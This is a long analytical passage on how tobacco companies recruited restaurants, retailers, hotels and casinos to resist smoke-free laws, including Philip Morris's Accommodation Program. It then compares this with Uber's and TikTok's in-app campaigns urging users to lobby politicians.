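The tobacco companies' case to businesses depended on the claim that bans cost money, and by the early 2000s researchers had tested it many times. Scollo, Lal and colleagues (2003), again including Glantz, searched for every study produced before the end of August 2002 and included 97 in *Review of the quality of studies on the economic effects*.

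The reviewers asked who had paid for each study, whether other experts had reviewed it and how well it was designed. *Summary of Studies Assessing the Economic Impact of Smoke-Free Policies* (Scollo and Lal, 2004) describes a good study as one that uses objective measures such as tax receipts, covers several years before and after the law, uses suitable statistical methods and allows for changes in the wider economy. Without that allowance, a ban that starts in a recession will seem to have driven customers away.

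Of the studies with tobacco industry support, 94% found that smoke-free laws hurt business, while none of the others did. The studies that found harm were also much more likely to rely on owners' opinions or predictions, and less likely to have been peer reviewed. The best-designed studies all found no effect or a gain.

This is strong evidence against a typical loss of anything like 30%. It is slightly suspicious, though, that no independent study found a loss, since an occasional study should find one by chance. Researchers who opposed smoking may have been slow to publish results that would help the industry. Some businesses could also lose money even if the average effect was zero. If a bar full of smoking regulars lost money while a family restaurant down the street gained it, the bar's owner would be the one to object at the council meeting.

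Gambling is the clearest exception. *Tribal casinos in California* cites a reported loss of gaming revenue in the Australian state of Victoria after smoke-free laws there. A loss makes sense because gamblers are more likely than other people to smoke, and smokers stop playing when they go outside for a cigarette. Ordinary bars seem to have done better. ACS CAN, a cancer charity's lobbying arm, lists studies from several states that found no harm to bar sales, and cites a 2007 study that found no significant effect on bars' resale value.

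### Fear, payments and the 30% figure

Owners had reason to worry about a ban in one small city. "You can just walk from here to another city," said the owner of the Saloon in Beverly Hills, who reported a 45% drop. Spivak said that business people who were unsure whether their clients smoked took them elsewhere. The hotel exemption created the same problem within the city. In all these cases, owners complained about competitors who could still allow smoking, which a wider ban would have prevented.

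The California Restaurant Association, the state's established trade body, wanted a statewide rule that would treat all restaurants equally, and it supported a bill to ban smoking in every workplace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Restaurants Weigh Ban on Smoking*. During the fight over Proposition 188, coalitions invented by public relations firms claimed to speak for restaurants, even though the largest real association had backed the kind of law the proposition would have cancelled.

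Hotels worried instead about losing foreign visitors, a problem a state law could not fix. In the Los Angeles Times' *Council Rejects Strict Anti-Smoking Law*, the manager of the Beverly Hills Hotel predicted that a stricter ordinance could cost the city $7 million in hotel revenue by deterring European and Asian visitors. Nobody could yet check whether this forecast was right. The council rejected the ordinance, although the neighbouring cities had banned smoking in restaurants by then.

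Tobacco companies mostly used their money to organise business owners who were already worried about smoking laws. Dearlove, Bialous and Glantz, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of the hospitality industry to maintain smoking*, found that the companies gave money to existing associations and created new ones where none would help. In California, much of the money went to consultants, lawyers and petition firms. Restaurant owners received services, such as a free lawsuit or a seat on a jet, so objecting cost them little. Without that help, the Beverly Hills owners might not have organised in the short time between the council's two votes.

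Dearlove and colleagues go further, warning health campaigners that, with rare exceptions, talking to an organised restaurant association is in effect talking to the tobacco industry. That seems too strong for California, where the state restaurant association and Sacramento's Chamber of Commerce both supported restrictions. The National Cancer Institute also cites Massachusetts studies that found local workplace smoking rules were generally popular with business owners.

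Misinformation kept restaurateurs afraid of losing business even after the evidence contradicted that fear. In 1991 the Dolphin Group asked restaurateurs how much business they *thought* they had lost during the Beverly Hills ban. It then repeated the survey in Bellflower, another city near Los Angeles that had passed a smoke-free law. Both surveys put the loss at 30%, according to SourceWatch's *Dolphin Group*. Restaurants for a Sensible Voluntary Policy, another front group, run by Rudy Cole, sponsored them. A study of actual receipts commissioned by Bellflower's council found that restaurant revenue had risen by 2.4% during the ban.

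McAdam knew that an opinion survey was not enough, so he suggested paying the accountants Price Waterhouse $25,000 for a study based on Californian tax data. Glantz and Balbach say that the study never appeared, either because nobody did the work or because the results were unhelpful. According to a 1993 Philip Morris email, the economic arguments were becoming less persuasive, and journalists and officials found Glantz's studies more credible than restaurateurs' stories.

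Fear of losing customers was probably the most important of these influences. The companies could not have recruited many owners who felt safe, and owners believed the 30% figure because it matched what they already expected. But fear also made the support temporary. Once the customers stayed, these owners had no reason to keep opposing a ban, whereas a committed believer in smokers' rights would still have had one.

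### Australian shops and plain packaging

Shops had a more lasting interest in tobacco because they sold it. In 2010 the Australian government announced that all cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packs without logos or brand colours. That August the Alliance of Australian Retailers began a national advertising campaign against the plan.

Three tobacco manufacturers funded the alliance. TobaccoTactics' *Alliance of Australian Retailers* cites leaked documents that put the amounts at A$2.2 million from British American Tobacco, A$2.16 million from Philip Morris and A$1.08 million from Imperial Tobacco. A Philip Morris director, Chris Argent, confirmed the industry's backing when the campaign started, according to International Business Times' *Philip Morris backs ad blitz against Labor's tobacco packaging plan*, and the alliance soon named its funders on its website.

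The leaks, which reached the press in September, showed that the tobacco industry controlled the alliance. Philip Morris had a contract with the Civic Group, the public relations firm that ran the alliance, and the industry approved who would give interviews and managed the lobbying strategy. In one email Argent asked the firm which messages Philip Morris should deliver "in its own voice versus using third-party's". The firm proposed to keep damaging ministers' political standing until they gave way. Of the arguments it suggested, only the warning about illegal imports had much to do with running a shop. The others included the risk that tobacco companies would claim compensation for their lost trademarks and a possible breach of international treaties.

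Shopkeepers had some reason to join the opposition to plain packs. If the packs led customers to quit or buy smuggled cigarettes, shops would lose sales of both cigarettes and whatever else those customers bought on the same visit.

Many shops around the world also depend on display payments from cigarette manufacturers. A manufacturer pays the shop, in cash or discounts, to put its brands in a good position, and may supply the cabinet free. The shop has to keep to the agreed layout, and if it loses the discount it may have to charge more than its competitors. The manufacturer's sales representative visits regularly to check the display and can bring a petition or poster. Plain packaging makes a prominent display less valuable to the manufacturer, so a shop that receives these payments has its own reason to oppose the policy, whatever the shopkeeper thinks about smoking.

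Trade associations also had financial ties to tobacco companies. All three manufacturers were corporate members of the newsagents' association, a core member of the alliance, according to STOP's *Australian Lotteries and Newsagents Association (ALNA)*. The companies could therefore reach thousands of small shops through the association without persuading each one.

Coles and Woolworths, the two big supermarket chains, repudiated the campaign, and the Australian Association of Convenience Stores withdrew from it. Supermarkets sell thousands of other products, so they had less to lose from plain packs than small shops did, and a public association with cigarette companies could do more harm to their national reputations. Without the chains, the alliance mainly represented small shops, which were more sympathetic but also more dependent on the manufacturers.

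Parliament passed the law in 2011 despite the alliance's campaign, and plain packs became compulsory in December 2012. The leaks may have made it easier for politicians to dismiss the shopkeepers' objections. The alliance did not apply to close until October 2019. Philip Morris kept using the method, and TobaccoTactics' *PMI Mobilised Support from Retailers* describes similar retailers' movements that the company created and financed in Europe.

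### A stronger constituency than smokers

Businesses were a stronger constituency than smokers, at least when politicians made the decision. Pubs in New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, are an example. For *Political dynamics promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, Bryan-Jones and Chapman (2006) interviewed 21 people involved in the state's smoking policy. The state had banned smoking in restaurants in 2000 with little resistance, but set July 2007 as the date for a ban in pubs and clubs. Even then, the hospitality industry won a rule allowing smoking in areas up to 75% enclosed.

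The interviewees disagreed about why. Nearly all of them, including many of the politicians, credited the pub and club industry's political donations. Two political advisers said donations mattered little or not at all, and that ministers feared job losses. That explanation may be partly right, although advisers to a governing party would prefer it. Pub and club owners were often prominent local people, and one adviser said a relative whose whole livelihood depended on a pub was more persuasive than a lobbyist's forecast. Politicians also saw no large group of voters demanding an end to smoking in pubs, so the owners faced little opposition.

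The pub industry's main association had acknowledged direct support from tobacco companies. But it already had members with pubs in nearly every town and its own reasons to object to bans, so it could replace the tobacco industry as their main public opponent, which no smokers' group managed to do.

The free-rider problem was also less serious for businesses. A town might have several thousand smokers but only 30 restaurants, and each owner had much more money at stake than a smoker who would have to step outside. Trade associations had already collected dues and hired staff. When Forest asked shopkeepers to join a smokers' group, almost none did, but many could oppose a law through an association they already belonged to.

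Businesses still left the tobacco companies to pay for the campaigns, as the figures from Sacramento and Proposition 188 show. They also helped the companies less when the public, rather than local officials, made the decision. In 1990 voters in Lodi, a farming town in California's Central Valley, upheld a smoke-free law despite R.J. Reynolds's letters and a local opposition group. In April 1994 Long Beach voters approved a new ordinance with 68% of the vote, after their council had backed down. A restaurant owner's story could persuade three members of a county board, but most voters were customers, and most customers did not smoke.

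The business case had another weakness: sales figures could disprove it, whereas they could not disprove a claim about smokers' rights. Each new ban produced figures that owners in the next town could look up. By the late 1990s, 227 American communities had banned smoking in restaurants completely.

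## The Accommodation Program and Courtesy of Choice

The Californian restaurant coalitions usually appeared after a council had proposed a smoking law. From 1989 Philip Morris also ran a programme that could reach restaurants and hotels before anyone proposed a law. It offered them ways to deal with smoke without banning smoking. The company called it the Accommodation Program in the United States and mostly Courtesy of Choice abroad.

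### From harm to manners

In the late 1980s the Tobacco Institute considered a plan called "Operation Downunder", under which the companies would accept weak restrictions instead of opposing all of them. Dearlove and colleagues found that the Institute rejected the plan, fearing it would draw attention to smoking in public places and make stricter rules harder to fight. Philip Morris disagreed and went ahead with its own version.

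The companies were losing the argument about whether smoke harmed bystanders, so Philip Morris asked instead whether smokers and non-smokers could be courteous to each other. Almost anyone would say yes, and it seemed to follow that restaurant owners could arrange the seating without government help, although moving tables would address only annoyance and not lung cancer. Philip Morris (1998) still took this approach in an August statement, which acknowledged that second-hand smoke annoyed some people and proposed to relieve the annoyance without a ban.

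Philip Morris tested the Accommodation Program in Pittsburgh in June 1989, just after the city passed a law restricting smoking in public places. It put up 50 billboards, advertised in almost every local publication and recruited about 100 restaurants. The trial cost $2–4 million, or $20,000–40,000 per restaurant, so most of the money must have gone on persuading the public rather than helping restaurants. Guy Smith, a company vice-president, was delighted that health campaigners were struggling to respond, "because it is so difficult to criticize".

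Some of those campaigners thought the company wanted to confuse restaurants about the new law, because its welcome sign competed with the no-smoking signs the law required. Dearlove and colleagues concluded from the internal papers that Philip Morris cared more about testing whether such a campaign could make smoking more socially acceptable. The company judged the trial a success based on its own survey, and the campaign spread to other American cities.

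### What a restaurant received

SourceWatch's *Accommodation Program* dates the programme to 1994, probably because Philip Morris began promoting it nationally around then. The company described it to the press as a "free customer service program". It gave participating restaurants free door signs and table cards. These showed a circle like the yin-yang symbol, half red and half green, with a lit cigarette in the green half and the words "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". Philip Morris also offered advice on ventilation, and in some cities its advertisements named the businesses taking part, so owners got free publicity with very little commitment.

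Philip Morris wanted allies in return. In a June 1995 report, its staff called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", because restaurants and hotels mostly did not sell cigarettes. The programme gave the company a friendly reason to visit owners and speak at trade shows. There, its representatives warned that smoking restrictions would cause deep and lasting losses, a claim the better studies contradict. When a council later proposed a smoking law, the company already knew which local owners might speak against it.

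Ventilation could strengthen the alliance, because an owner who had spent thousands of dollars on new equipment would have wasted much of that money if a ban followed. Philip Morris started a separate ventilation programme in 1998. UCSF (2002), announcing a website by Stanton Glantz for the restaurant trade, warned owners that ventilation systems cost far more than going smoke-free. That is surely right if customers stay, since a ban requires little more than a sign.

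By 2001 the tobacco industry was also funding and working with more than 65 U.S. hospitality groups, including the National Restaurant Association and many state associations, according to Dearlove and colleagues. That figure covers the whole industry, not just Philip Morris, and some of these groups would have opposed smoking bans without any money. New Hampshire's lodging and restaurant association received funds from Philip Morris and Reynolds and opposed a bill to end smoking in all restaurants. A committee that had first recommended the bill later held it back.

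The programme also gave politicians a milder law to pass. Where residents pressed for a full ban, restaurateurs typically proposed a "Red Light Green Light" law, which required little more than a sign at the door showing whether smoking was allowed. In a January 1994 speech to suppliers, described in SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Magazine 890300*, Philip Morris vice-president Ellen Merlo paired the programme with the company's push for preemption.

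### Atlanta during the 1996 Olympics

The 1996 Summer Olympics in Atlanta show the programme at full scale. The organisers had made the sports venues smoke-free, so Philip Morris concentrated on the rest of the city. *Smoke Rings* (Lee, Fooks and colleagues, 2015) reconstructs the campaign from company papers. Philip Morris got an endorsement from the Atlanta Convention and Visitors Bureau and named Atlanta a "Model City of Accommodation". It put signs in almost 1,000 businesses and persuaded 25% of restaurants to enlarge their smoking areas. Visitors could get guides to places with smoking sections from booths at transport stops.

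These figures come from the company, and nobody outside it seems to have checked them. It's also unclear whether the 25% refers to all of Atlanta's restaurants or only to those in the programme. A restaurant could have added only two tables to its smoking area, or could have planned to enlarge it anyway for the foreign visitors. The number of signs is easier to believe, because the company supplied the signs and could count them.

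In public Philip Morris presented all this as hospitality, but internally it wrote of "new advertising opportunities". In 1995 it paid for eight glass-walled smoking lounges at Atlanta's airport, where Marlboro signs were more prominent than those of the Accommodation Program. According to company papers, cigarette sales there rose from 20 packs a day to 100. The extra 80 packs a day, or about 29,000 a year, were trivial for a company of that size, so the lounges were probably worth more as advertising and as a demonstration that an airport could separate smokers without sending them outside.

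### An international programme under the hotels' name

Philip Morris had also tested the courtesy theme in Belgium. A 1987 royal decree required restaurants to install ventilation and create smoking sections, but the government did little to explain it, so the company ran a courtesy campaign. It later worked with the Belgian manufacturers' association to help draft a 1993 decree on workplace smoking. The final text called for "mutual tolerance, respect of individual liberties, and courtesy".

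The worldwide programme eventually had three parts. Courtesy of Choice was for hotels and larger restaurants, which would have separate smoking and non-smoking areas with ventilation between them. Traditional Hospitality was for small bars and cafés, where everyone would share one ventilated room. A Smoking Place provided lounges in large public spaces such as airports.

The International Hotel and Restaurant Association, a federation of national trade bodies with consultative status at the United Nations, ran the accommodation programmes with public relations firms and ventilation experts. Philip Morris supplied the strategy, oversight and money, as Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández (2011) show in *The so-called "Spanish model"*. The association launched Courtesy of Choice at its Sydney congress in October 1994, and a Philip Morris manager was pleased that people were treating it as "a hospitality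 initiative, not a tobacco program!"

The hotel associations knew that Philip Morris was paying and willingly took the money, but they didn't want the publicity. That year Philip Morris spent $50,000 on the association directly, $160,000 on a pilot project in hotels and $60,000 on its own membership. HOTREC, which lobbied for hotels and restaurants in Brussels, took $20,000 towards a policy paper but asked Philip Morris to stay discreet or use the name of its food subsidiary, Kraft Jacobs Suchard.

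According to Philip Morris's figures, the programme grew from 460 sites in nine countries in 1995 to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999. Its annual cost rose from about $1 million to $15 million, while the cost per site fell from about $2,200 to $1,800. The company chose some sites because lawmakers or judges ate there, including the restaurants of the Belgian and Dutch parliaments, the European Parliament in Strasbourg and the European Court of Human Rights. These restaurants were meant to show them that smoking sections worked.

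A 1999 internal report argued that smoking bans would keep spreading and were damaging the business, that accommodation could prevent them, and that Philip Morris should therefore pay for all or most of it. According to the report, the direct loss of sales mattered less than the effect on smoking's social acceptability, because a restaurant ban marks smoking as antisocial to everyone there.

### Weak laws in Latin America

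By June 1999 the programme was running in 17 Latin American countries. *"Accommodating" smoke-free policies* (Sebrié and Glantz, 2007) argues that the programme's most important result was preventing serious smoke-free laws, and its best example is Costa Rica.

A bill to end smoking in Costa Rican workplaces and on public transport had been before Congress since 1992, and in 1994 Philip Morris's public relations agency made the country its top priority. The law that passed in 1995 allowed smoking areas even in cinemas, museums and medical centres. When the president of Congress proposed a stricter law in 1998, Philip Morris planned to have ventilation engineers brief the committees and a well-known hotelier or restaurateur speak up for Courtesy of Choice. Congress rejected the bill. In a 2000 newsletter, the company said legislators had seen no need to intervene because Courtesy of Choice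 had been dealing with the problem for almost five years.

Company staff had an interest in taking the credit, but the explanation is plausible because a legislator who does not want to fight the restaurant trade can point to an existing voluntary scheme. Costa Rica's restaurant association also claimed credit for the result.

Elsewhere it is harder to separate the programme's effects from those of ordinary lobbying. In 1992, two years before Courtesy of Choice began, Argentina's Congress passed a law that would have ended smoking in most public places, and the president vetoed it within days after an industry campaign. In April 2007 Uruguay was the only Latin American country with a complete national ban, and it had been in the programme. The few countries that had not taken part had no such ban. So the programme probably helped to delay laws in some countries, but Latin America would have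 had few such laws in those years even without it.

Public opinion in Latin America was against the companies. In 1997, research for Philip Morris in four Latin American countries found that about 80% of people thought other people's smoke was a long-term health risk. A 2001 survey in Argentina's main cities found that 94% of people, and 89% of smokers, supported smoke-free places. The courtesy argument still worked on legislators and trade associations. *Smokefree Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Sebrié, Schoj and colleagues, 2012) reports significant progress on smoke-free laws after a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco took effect in 2005.

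### The "Spanish model"

Spain wrote accommodation into a law that took effect in January 2006. Bars and restaurants smaller than 100 square metres could choose whether to allow smoking, while larger ones had to confine it to separate rooms. Schneider and colleagues point out that the rule for small venues matches Traditional Hospitality and the rule for large ones matches Courtesy of Choice. Philip Morris had been running its programme in Spain since 1996, and had also commissioned a study that predicted an earlier bill would cut restaurant revenue by 7%.

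Opponents of full smoking bans in other countries could now cite Spain's partial ban. Schneider and colleagues counted nine European countries, including Spain, and five in Latin America that adopted partial bans of this general kind between 2006 and 2010. After Uruguay banned smoking completely, a tobacco company there ran advertisements about "Spain and the freedom to choose".

Four of the nine European countries (Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Croatia) had never been in the Philip Morris programme. The company had stayed out of Germany to avoid offending the national manufacturers' association, yet the hotel and restaurant association, the liberal party and tobacco lobbyists there all called for the Spanish solution in 2007 and 2008. Exempting small bars is a fairly obvious compromise that politicians might well have thought of without Philip Morris. The programme contributed by having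 associations, engineers and model restaurants ready to support it.

Spain gave up the model after five years, when the government removed every exception for bars and restaurants in January 2011. Evaluations of the law had been unfavourable, and Ireland and the United Kingdom had banned smoking in pubs without disaster. Larger restaurants that had built smoking rooms could no longer use them for smoking. Greece dropped its own size rule even faster, replacing a partial ban in 2009 with an almost complete one in 2010, and Bavaria's voters chose a full ban in a referendum.

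Spain's partial law did some good, since it banned smoking in most workplaces and Spaniards' overall exposure to second-hand smoke fell between 2006 and 2010. Supporters of accommodation could fairly argue that the compromise prepared the public for the full ban. The companies could also count five more years of smoking in Spanish bars as a success. We can't tell whether Spain would have accepted a full ban in 2006, but Ireland had accepted one two years earlier.

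### The case for the owner's choice

The argument for accommodation is worth considering separately from its sponsor. A restaurant is private property, nobody has to eat there, and customers can see from a sign at the door whether smoking is allowed. If enough people dislike smoke, some owners will go smoke-free to attract them. Others will cater to smokers, and both groups get what they want. A ban removes the restaurants that cater to smokers, even if everyone in them would rather keep them.

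Hotels provide some evidence that owners respond to demand. California's 1995 workplace smoking ban let hotels allow smoking in up to 65% of their rooms, a compromise between health campaigners and a hotel industry worried about its income. In *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation*, Zakarian, Quintana and colleagues (2017) surveyed 383 hotels and other lodgings in the state in 2009–10. These properties allowed smoking in only 6.9% of their rooms, and 61% of them had no smoking rooms. None planned to add any. In national trade surveys, the share of hotels with only non-smoking rooms rose from 38% in 2008 to 85% in 2016.

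This is good evidence for the market argument, but it was a bad outcome for a cigarette company that had promoted owner's choice to keep people smoking. Cheaper hotels changed much less. In 2016, 99% of luxury hotels had only non-smoking rooms, compared with 42% of economy hotels. Guests and cleaners at the hotels that still had smoking rooms were probably poorer than average.

Separating smokers from non-smokers inside a building also worked badly. More than 90% of the Californian hotels with smoking rooms had scattered them among the non-smoking rooms, and about half of these hotels sometimes gave smoking rooms to guests who had asked for non-smoking ones. Zakarian and colleagues cite research showing that partial bans fail to protect non-smokers, partly because smoke residues stay in a room long after the smoker has left.

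The bigger difficulty is that accommodation was an arrangement between customers, and the programme's materials hardly mentioned staff. A non-smoking diner can choose another restaurant for one evening, but a waiter in the smoking section breathes the smoke for a whole shift, several days a week. The possible defence that waiters also choose their jobs is weak where most restaurants allow smoking, and governments don't usually let workers accept exposure to a known cause of cancer in exchange for a job. Glantz asked in 2002 why hospitality workers should face smoke that the law kept away from other employees, and the advocates of accommodation never had a good answer.

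In 2010 the Netherlands lifted its smoking ban for bars of up to 70 square metres that were run by their owners without employees. News reports said this covered over 3,000 of the country's roughly 5,500 bars. Letting the owner choose is most reasonable in these bars, because the only person working in the smoke is the one who decided to allow it. The exemption did not cover hotels, casinos or restaurants with waiters, the businesses Philip Morris most wanted to reach.

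### What ventilation can do

Ventilation would also answer the objection about staff if it made smoky air safe, but that is hard to do. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of smoke is roughly the rate at which cigarettes produce it divided by the rate at which clean air replaces it. Doubling the airflow halves the concentration, and removing 99% of the smoke would take a hundred times the airflow, which would be expensive and very draughty. A sealed smoking room with its own extraction protects people outside it much better, but staff still have to go in to serve drinks and empty the ashtrays.

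Engineers can design a system to keep a gas below a known safe level, but no health authority has identified an acceptable level of second-hand smoke. The 2006 Surgeon General's report, quoted by ACHR News (2006), extended the 1986 finding about smoking sections to air cleaning and ventilation, which also "cannot eliminate exposures". Philip Morris recommended ventilation equipment for comfort, although the dispute was about disease, and the website for its ventilation programme stated that the company did not "purport to address health effects" of second-hand smoke.

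ASHRAE, the professional body for ventilation engineers, took years to settle its position on indoor smoking. Its 1989 standard for indoor air assumed a moderate amount of smoking. When a committee proposed a health-based standard in 1996, the tobacco industry organised a campaign that produced over 900 comments, and Philip Morris gave casinos six templates for their comments. ASHRAE's board rejected the draft in 1997, but the standard it published in 1999 assumed no smoking. By 2006 its president was saying that only a smoking ban would effectively eliminate the health risk indoors. ASHRAE's *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (2026) maintains that position and applies the same caution to vaping.

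ASHRAE's position is especially persuasive because many of its members design or sell ventilation systems. They would have gained from a rule that let any bar continue to allow smoking if it bought better ventilation.

### Casinos

ASHRAE's 2026 statement lists casinos among the places where many laws still permit smoking, but casinos were not obvious allies for the tobacco companies at first. In 1996 Philip Morris arranged for a University of Nevada professor to estimate how OSHA's proposed workplace rule would affect the state. The professor predicted that the state would lose 20,000 to 30,000 jobs, and two chambers of commerce presented the study as its sponsors without mentioning Philip Morris. Even so, the company's staff noted in early 1998 that the gambling industry did not feel threatened by the rule.

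Casinos later became much more active, and they had better reasons than restaurants did. Many had already paid for expensive ventilation, and some evidence supported their fear of losing revenue. In Montana, casino and tavern owners obtained a 2003 state law that exempted any place with licensed gambling machines from stricter local smoking rules. A permit cost $200 a year, so a bar could avoid a city's ban by buying one.

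New Jersey still exempts casinos from its indoor smoking law. O'Connor (2026) reports in *Smoke-Free Group* that in August 2026 a campaign group urged Atlantic City's nine casinos to ban smoking on their gaming floors, arguing that the city would benefit. Carter (2026) reports in *Un collectif anti-tabac demande l'interdiction de fumer dans les casinos d'Atlantic City* that bills to end the exemption have had support in the legislature but have not reached a vote. As with Beverly Hills restaurants, a wider law would stop smokers from moving to a nearby competitor, although they could still go to another state.

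Other casinos are adding smoke-free areas by choice. The Palms in Las Vegas announced one in August 2026, and *Another Las Vegas Casino Bets on Smoke-Free Gaming* (O'Connor, 2026) attributes the trend to players' growing dislike of the smell. The Seminole Hard Rock casino in Tampa planned a temporary smoke-free casino that month, ahead of a major renovation (Mitic, 2026, *Hard Rock Tampa Opens Temporary Smoke-Free Casino*). Casinos can do this without tobacco money because they want both smokers and non-smokers as customers. Smoke-free areas give non-smokers somewhere to gamble, but dealers on the other floors still work in the smoke.

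## Apps that asked their users to lobby: Uber, TikTok and cryptocurrency

Philip Morris needed door signs, trade associations and recruiters in bars to reach smokers and the businesses that served them. An app company such as Uber can show every customer a political message while they order a taxi, with a button that emails the mayor. This removes most of the cost of organising, but the campaign still depends on users caring enough to send the email and on politicians caring about the emails they receive.

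### Why politicians might defer to an app's users

Politicians may go easy on a popular app even if nobody organises its users. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this "platform power" and argue that politicians fear the anger of voters who would lose something they use every day. Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying and donations, or by the threat that a company will invest elsewhere. That threat is weak for Google and Facebook, because they employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop investing in their products over a new rule.

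This power requires users who both like a service and depend on it, as Amazon's do. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it, so they are glad when a regulator holds down its prices. They love Lego but could manage without it. Cigarette companies were closer to the electricity company in this respect, because their customers were extremely dependent but many wished they weren't.

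Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance to break down when an issue sets users against the company. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big internet companies. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy law that had attracted little public attention, and outrage at the revelations helped strengthen it.

They also expect it to break down when people think as citizens rather than consumers. In Denmark, opponents of Uber talked about tax evasion by its drivers and what this would do to the welfare state. The largest union paid for comic videos about a character called "Poul Uberman", which got over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

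The users also have to vote where the decision is made. Airbnb's guests mostly live outside the cities they visit, so a city council can ignore them more safely than Uber's riders. Courts and regulators don't face elections. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free, limited internet service in India and urged people to send supportive comments to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning its consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the service.

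The theory is plausible but hard to refute, because whenever a company loses, someone can say afterwards that people must have been thinking as citizens. Culpepper and Thelen describe their article as mainly conceptual, and use their cases to illustrate the argument rather than test it. They do cite an experiment in Japan in which reminding people they were consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%, a fairly modest effect.

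### Uber in New York

In the summer of 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a cap on the number of cars that ride-hailing companies could add each year. Uber had about 25,000 cars in the city, compared with 13,000 yellow taxis. On 16 July it added a "De Blasio's Uber" tab to its app, showing the long waits Uber predicted under the cap. The Washington Times (2015) quotes the app's message, which asked riders to email the mayor and council and "Say 'NO' to de Blasio's Uber!"

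Six days later the city dropped the cap for the time being and agreed to a four-month traffic study instead (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor*). The emails probably helped, but Uber's leaders were also meeting city officials that week, so we can't tell how much.

The cap would have slowed the growth of Uber's fleet without taking away anything riders already had. The longer waits were Uber's own forecast, but the tab made them look as if they were already affecting the rider's next trip. Because the message was inside Uber's own app, riders could also see that the company was the one asking.

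Uber tried the same approach in 2018, when the council considered a one-year freeze on new vehicles and minimum pay for drivers. Riders saw the message "Arriving now: Higher prices and increased wait times". Fortune (2018) reports that Uber's representatives also phoned customers and offered to connect them to a local official so they could say "I support Uber". When one journalist declined, the caller asked, "You want the fares to go higher?" Citizens for a Sound Economy had used the same kind of patch-through call against New Jersey's tobacco tax.

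This time the council passed the freeze by 39 votes to 6. By then the city had about 80,000 ride-hailing vehicles making 17 million trips a month, according to *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018). Uber lost even though many more people relied on services like it than in 2015. If a platform's power depended only on how many people use it, Uber should have been stronger.

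But there was now a large and sympathetic group on the other side. Several professional drivers had killed themselves since the previous winter, which kept drivers' pay and debts in the news. The council had tied the freeze to better pay, and Uber had to say that it supported living wages while opposing the cap. In the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio, City Council, Advocates Celebrate Passage of For-Hire Vehicles Legislation* (2018), de Blasio said the city was "putting hardworking New Yorkers ahead of corporations". This fits Culpepper and Thelen's point about citizens and consumers, although councillors may have been more worried about drivers and traffic than about waiting times.

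The 2015 campaign still gave Uber three years to grow. That time was valuable because the freeze applied only to new vehicles and left existing ones on the road.

### Proposition 22

Uber did better when it could take the question to voters. A California law that took effect in 2020 would have made Uber treat its drivers as employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept drivers as independent contractors but promised them some minimum earnings and benefits. Uber promoted the measure to riders and drivers through its app. In August 2020, after a judge ordered them to comply with the law, Uber and Lyft threatened to suspend service in the state. Riders could therefore believe they might lose the service, or at least pay more for it.

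Voters approved the measure in November 2020 by about 59% to 41%, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. Thelen discussed the campaign in an interview with the political science site Good Authority and argued that platform power goes well beyond what companies gain from lobbying and campaign contributions.

However, the companies spent more than $200 million, roughly ten times what their opponents had, and nobody can separate the effect of the app messages from that of the television advertisements.

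The defeat of Proposition 188, Philip Morris's ballot measure in the same state, suggests that money alone does not explain why Proposition 22 passed. The tobacco companies outspent their opponents by about 14 to one but still lost heavily once voters learned who was behind the measure. Voters already knew who was behind Proposition 22. They had probably taken rides with the sponsor and mostly liked it, so opponents had little to expose.

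The two measures differed in other ways. Many drivers wanted to stay independent, for example, and a voter could support Proposition 22 for their sake. Still, the comparison is a good reason to doubt that open sponsorship always weakens a campaign.

### TikTok's calls to Congress

TikTok's users had more to lose than Uber's, and some of them earned a living from their videos. On 5 March 2024 members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, sell the app or have it removed from American app stores. From the following evening, a notice in the app warned users of a "total ban", asked for their ZIP code and told them to phone their representative. The notice was misleading because the bill allowed TikTok to continue under a new owner, although ByteDance might have refused to sell.

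Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024) quotes a Republican aide who said the phones were "completely bogged down". Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reports as many as 50 calls to some offices, and Fox Business' *Congress getting 'thousands' of phone calls from youth after TikTok bill* puts the total in the thousands. These figures are compatible, since 50 calls to each of 100 offices would be 5,000. The number of attempted calls was probably higher, because at least one office turned its phones off.

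TikTok claimed 170 million American users, or about 390,000 for each House district. Fifty callers in a district would be roughly one in 8,000 of those users, about the same share as South Carolina's smokers who were active in Reynolds's groups. TikTok could reach nearly all its users at once for almost nothing, and got its 50 callers in a day or so, but still only a tiny fraction of its users called.

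Many of the callers were children. An Iowa representative's office said most of its callers "sounded like they were in middle school" (McCullough, 2024, *TikTok users call Iowa Congress members after app warns of congressional ban*). Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* describes staff who dismissed the callers as uninformed or as pranksters. In Arlington, Texas, Reynolds had chosen whom to call and which councillors needed to hear from them, and 15 calls to each may have been enough. With its notice, TikTok apparently did not try to find callers who would impress a politician, such as shop owners who sold through the app.

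That Thursday afternoon, while the calls were still coming in, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. The full House passed it the next week, 352 to 65, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *In the News* (2024).

The bill's sponsors accused TikTok of a "blatant pressure campaign to intimidate members" in the House China Select Committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024). They had argued that a company under Chinese control could use the app to influence Americans, and TikTok strengthened their case by sending a notice that prompted thousands of teenagers to call Congress. Mike Gallagher, a sponsor, said that "in a weird way it almost proves the point".

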